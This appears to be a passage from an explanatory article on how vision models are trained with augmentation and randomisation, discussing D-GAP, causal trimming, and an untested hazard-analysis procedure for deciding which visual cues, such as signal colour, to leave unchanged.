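| Both, strength set by sensitivity (D-GAP) | 36.8 | 96.4 | 40.7 |

Developers gave these programs no information about habitats or tissue dyes, but the programs scored about as well as hand-designed augmentation at new cameras and better on the other two tasks. The comparison favours them somewhat, because they also used unlabelled images or recordings from the new sites, which a team preparing for places it has never photographed would not have. Developers also had to tune the blending ratios by hand.

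Measuring sensitivity helped only modestly. When Wang and colleagues replaced it in D-GAP with a fixed rule that mixed low frequencies, scores fell by 0.3 to 2.3 points on these three tasks and by 2.9 points on galaxy images. Each D-GAP training step took 90 milliseconds, compared with 24 for ordinary training.

A more serious weakness is that a network can be sensitive both to shortcuts and to features that define the answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity does not identify misleading features directly. As indirect support, they compared the most sensitive tenth of frequencies in pairs of galaxy images. The overlap was 0.555 for different classes from the same telescope and 0.545 for the same class from different telescopes. This suggests that sensitive frequencies depend partly on the telescope, but the difference is small.

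In the earlier two-lamp example, a rule that alters whatever the network relies on most would probably alter colour, the one feature it should preserve. The zero-frequency amplitude of each channel sets the image's average colour, so mixing amplitudes can change colours.

The method in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) alters an image in ways that should not affect the answer, finds the directions in which the network's internal features vary most, and treats those directions as irrelevant. Someone still has to choose alterations that preserve the real cue. The paper recommends analysing how the data was collected, and reports that testing the choices on a few labelled images from the new setting is most effective.

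### Listing the cues before setting the ranges

Data alone cannot always show which cues matter. If red is at the top of every signal in a dataset, no analysis of those images can show that a signal's meaning depends on colour rather than position. Someone who knows how signals work can supply that fact, but only if asked before training begins.

A hazard analysis, which lists the ways a system could cause harm, is a good place to check what is irrelevant to the task. The following procedure combines these findings but has not been tested.

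1. **List the dangerous mistakes.** Name both the right answer and the wrong one, such as reading a red light as green.
2. **Name the cues that separate the two answers.** Include cases where a usual cue is missing, such as a signal with one lamp or a pedestrian half hidden by a van.
3. **Find the smallest change in each cue that would change the answer.** Keep the total variation below it. Garcia and colleagues shifted each object's hue by up to 18 degrees and then the whole image's by up to 18 more, so one object's hue could move by 36.
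4. **Decide how to treat each cue.** Leave it alone, vary it within physical limits, or change the label with it. Randomise freely only what is on nobody's list.
5. **Inspect the finished training images.** Check them after every simulator, filter and generator has run, because any of these can alter a cue.
6. **Test on real images that require the cue.** Compare the model with one trained on milder randomisation, and narrow the range if dangerous confusions become more common.

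The table applies the first four steps to some earlier examples.

| Dangerous mistake | Cue to protect | Treatment | Safe to vary widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a red light as green | Hue of the lit lamp | Swap colours only with the label, and include signals with one lamp | Buildings, weather, signal housing |
| Driving onto the pavement | Kerb and surface texture | Mix restyled images with originals | Colours of cars and buildings |
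| Missing a person in the road | Body shape, and size for the distance | Place most people by rules and some in the road | Clothing, background |
| Picking up the wrong coloured object | Colour named in the instruction | Keep hue shifts small, or rewrite the instruction | Table, walls, robot |

The list will miss cues that people use without noticing, but the comparison in step 6 can reveal some of them.
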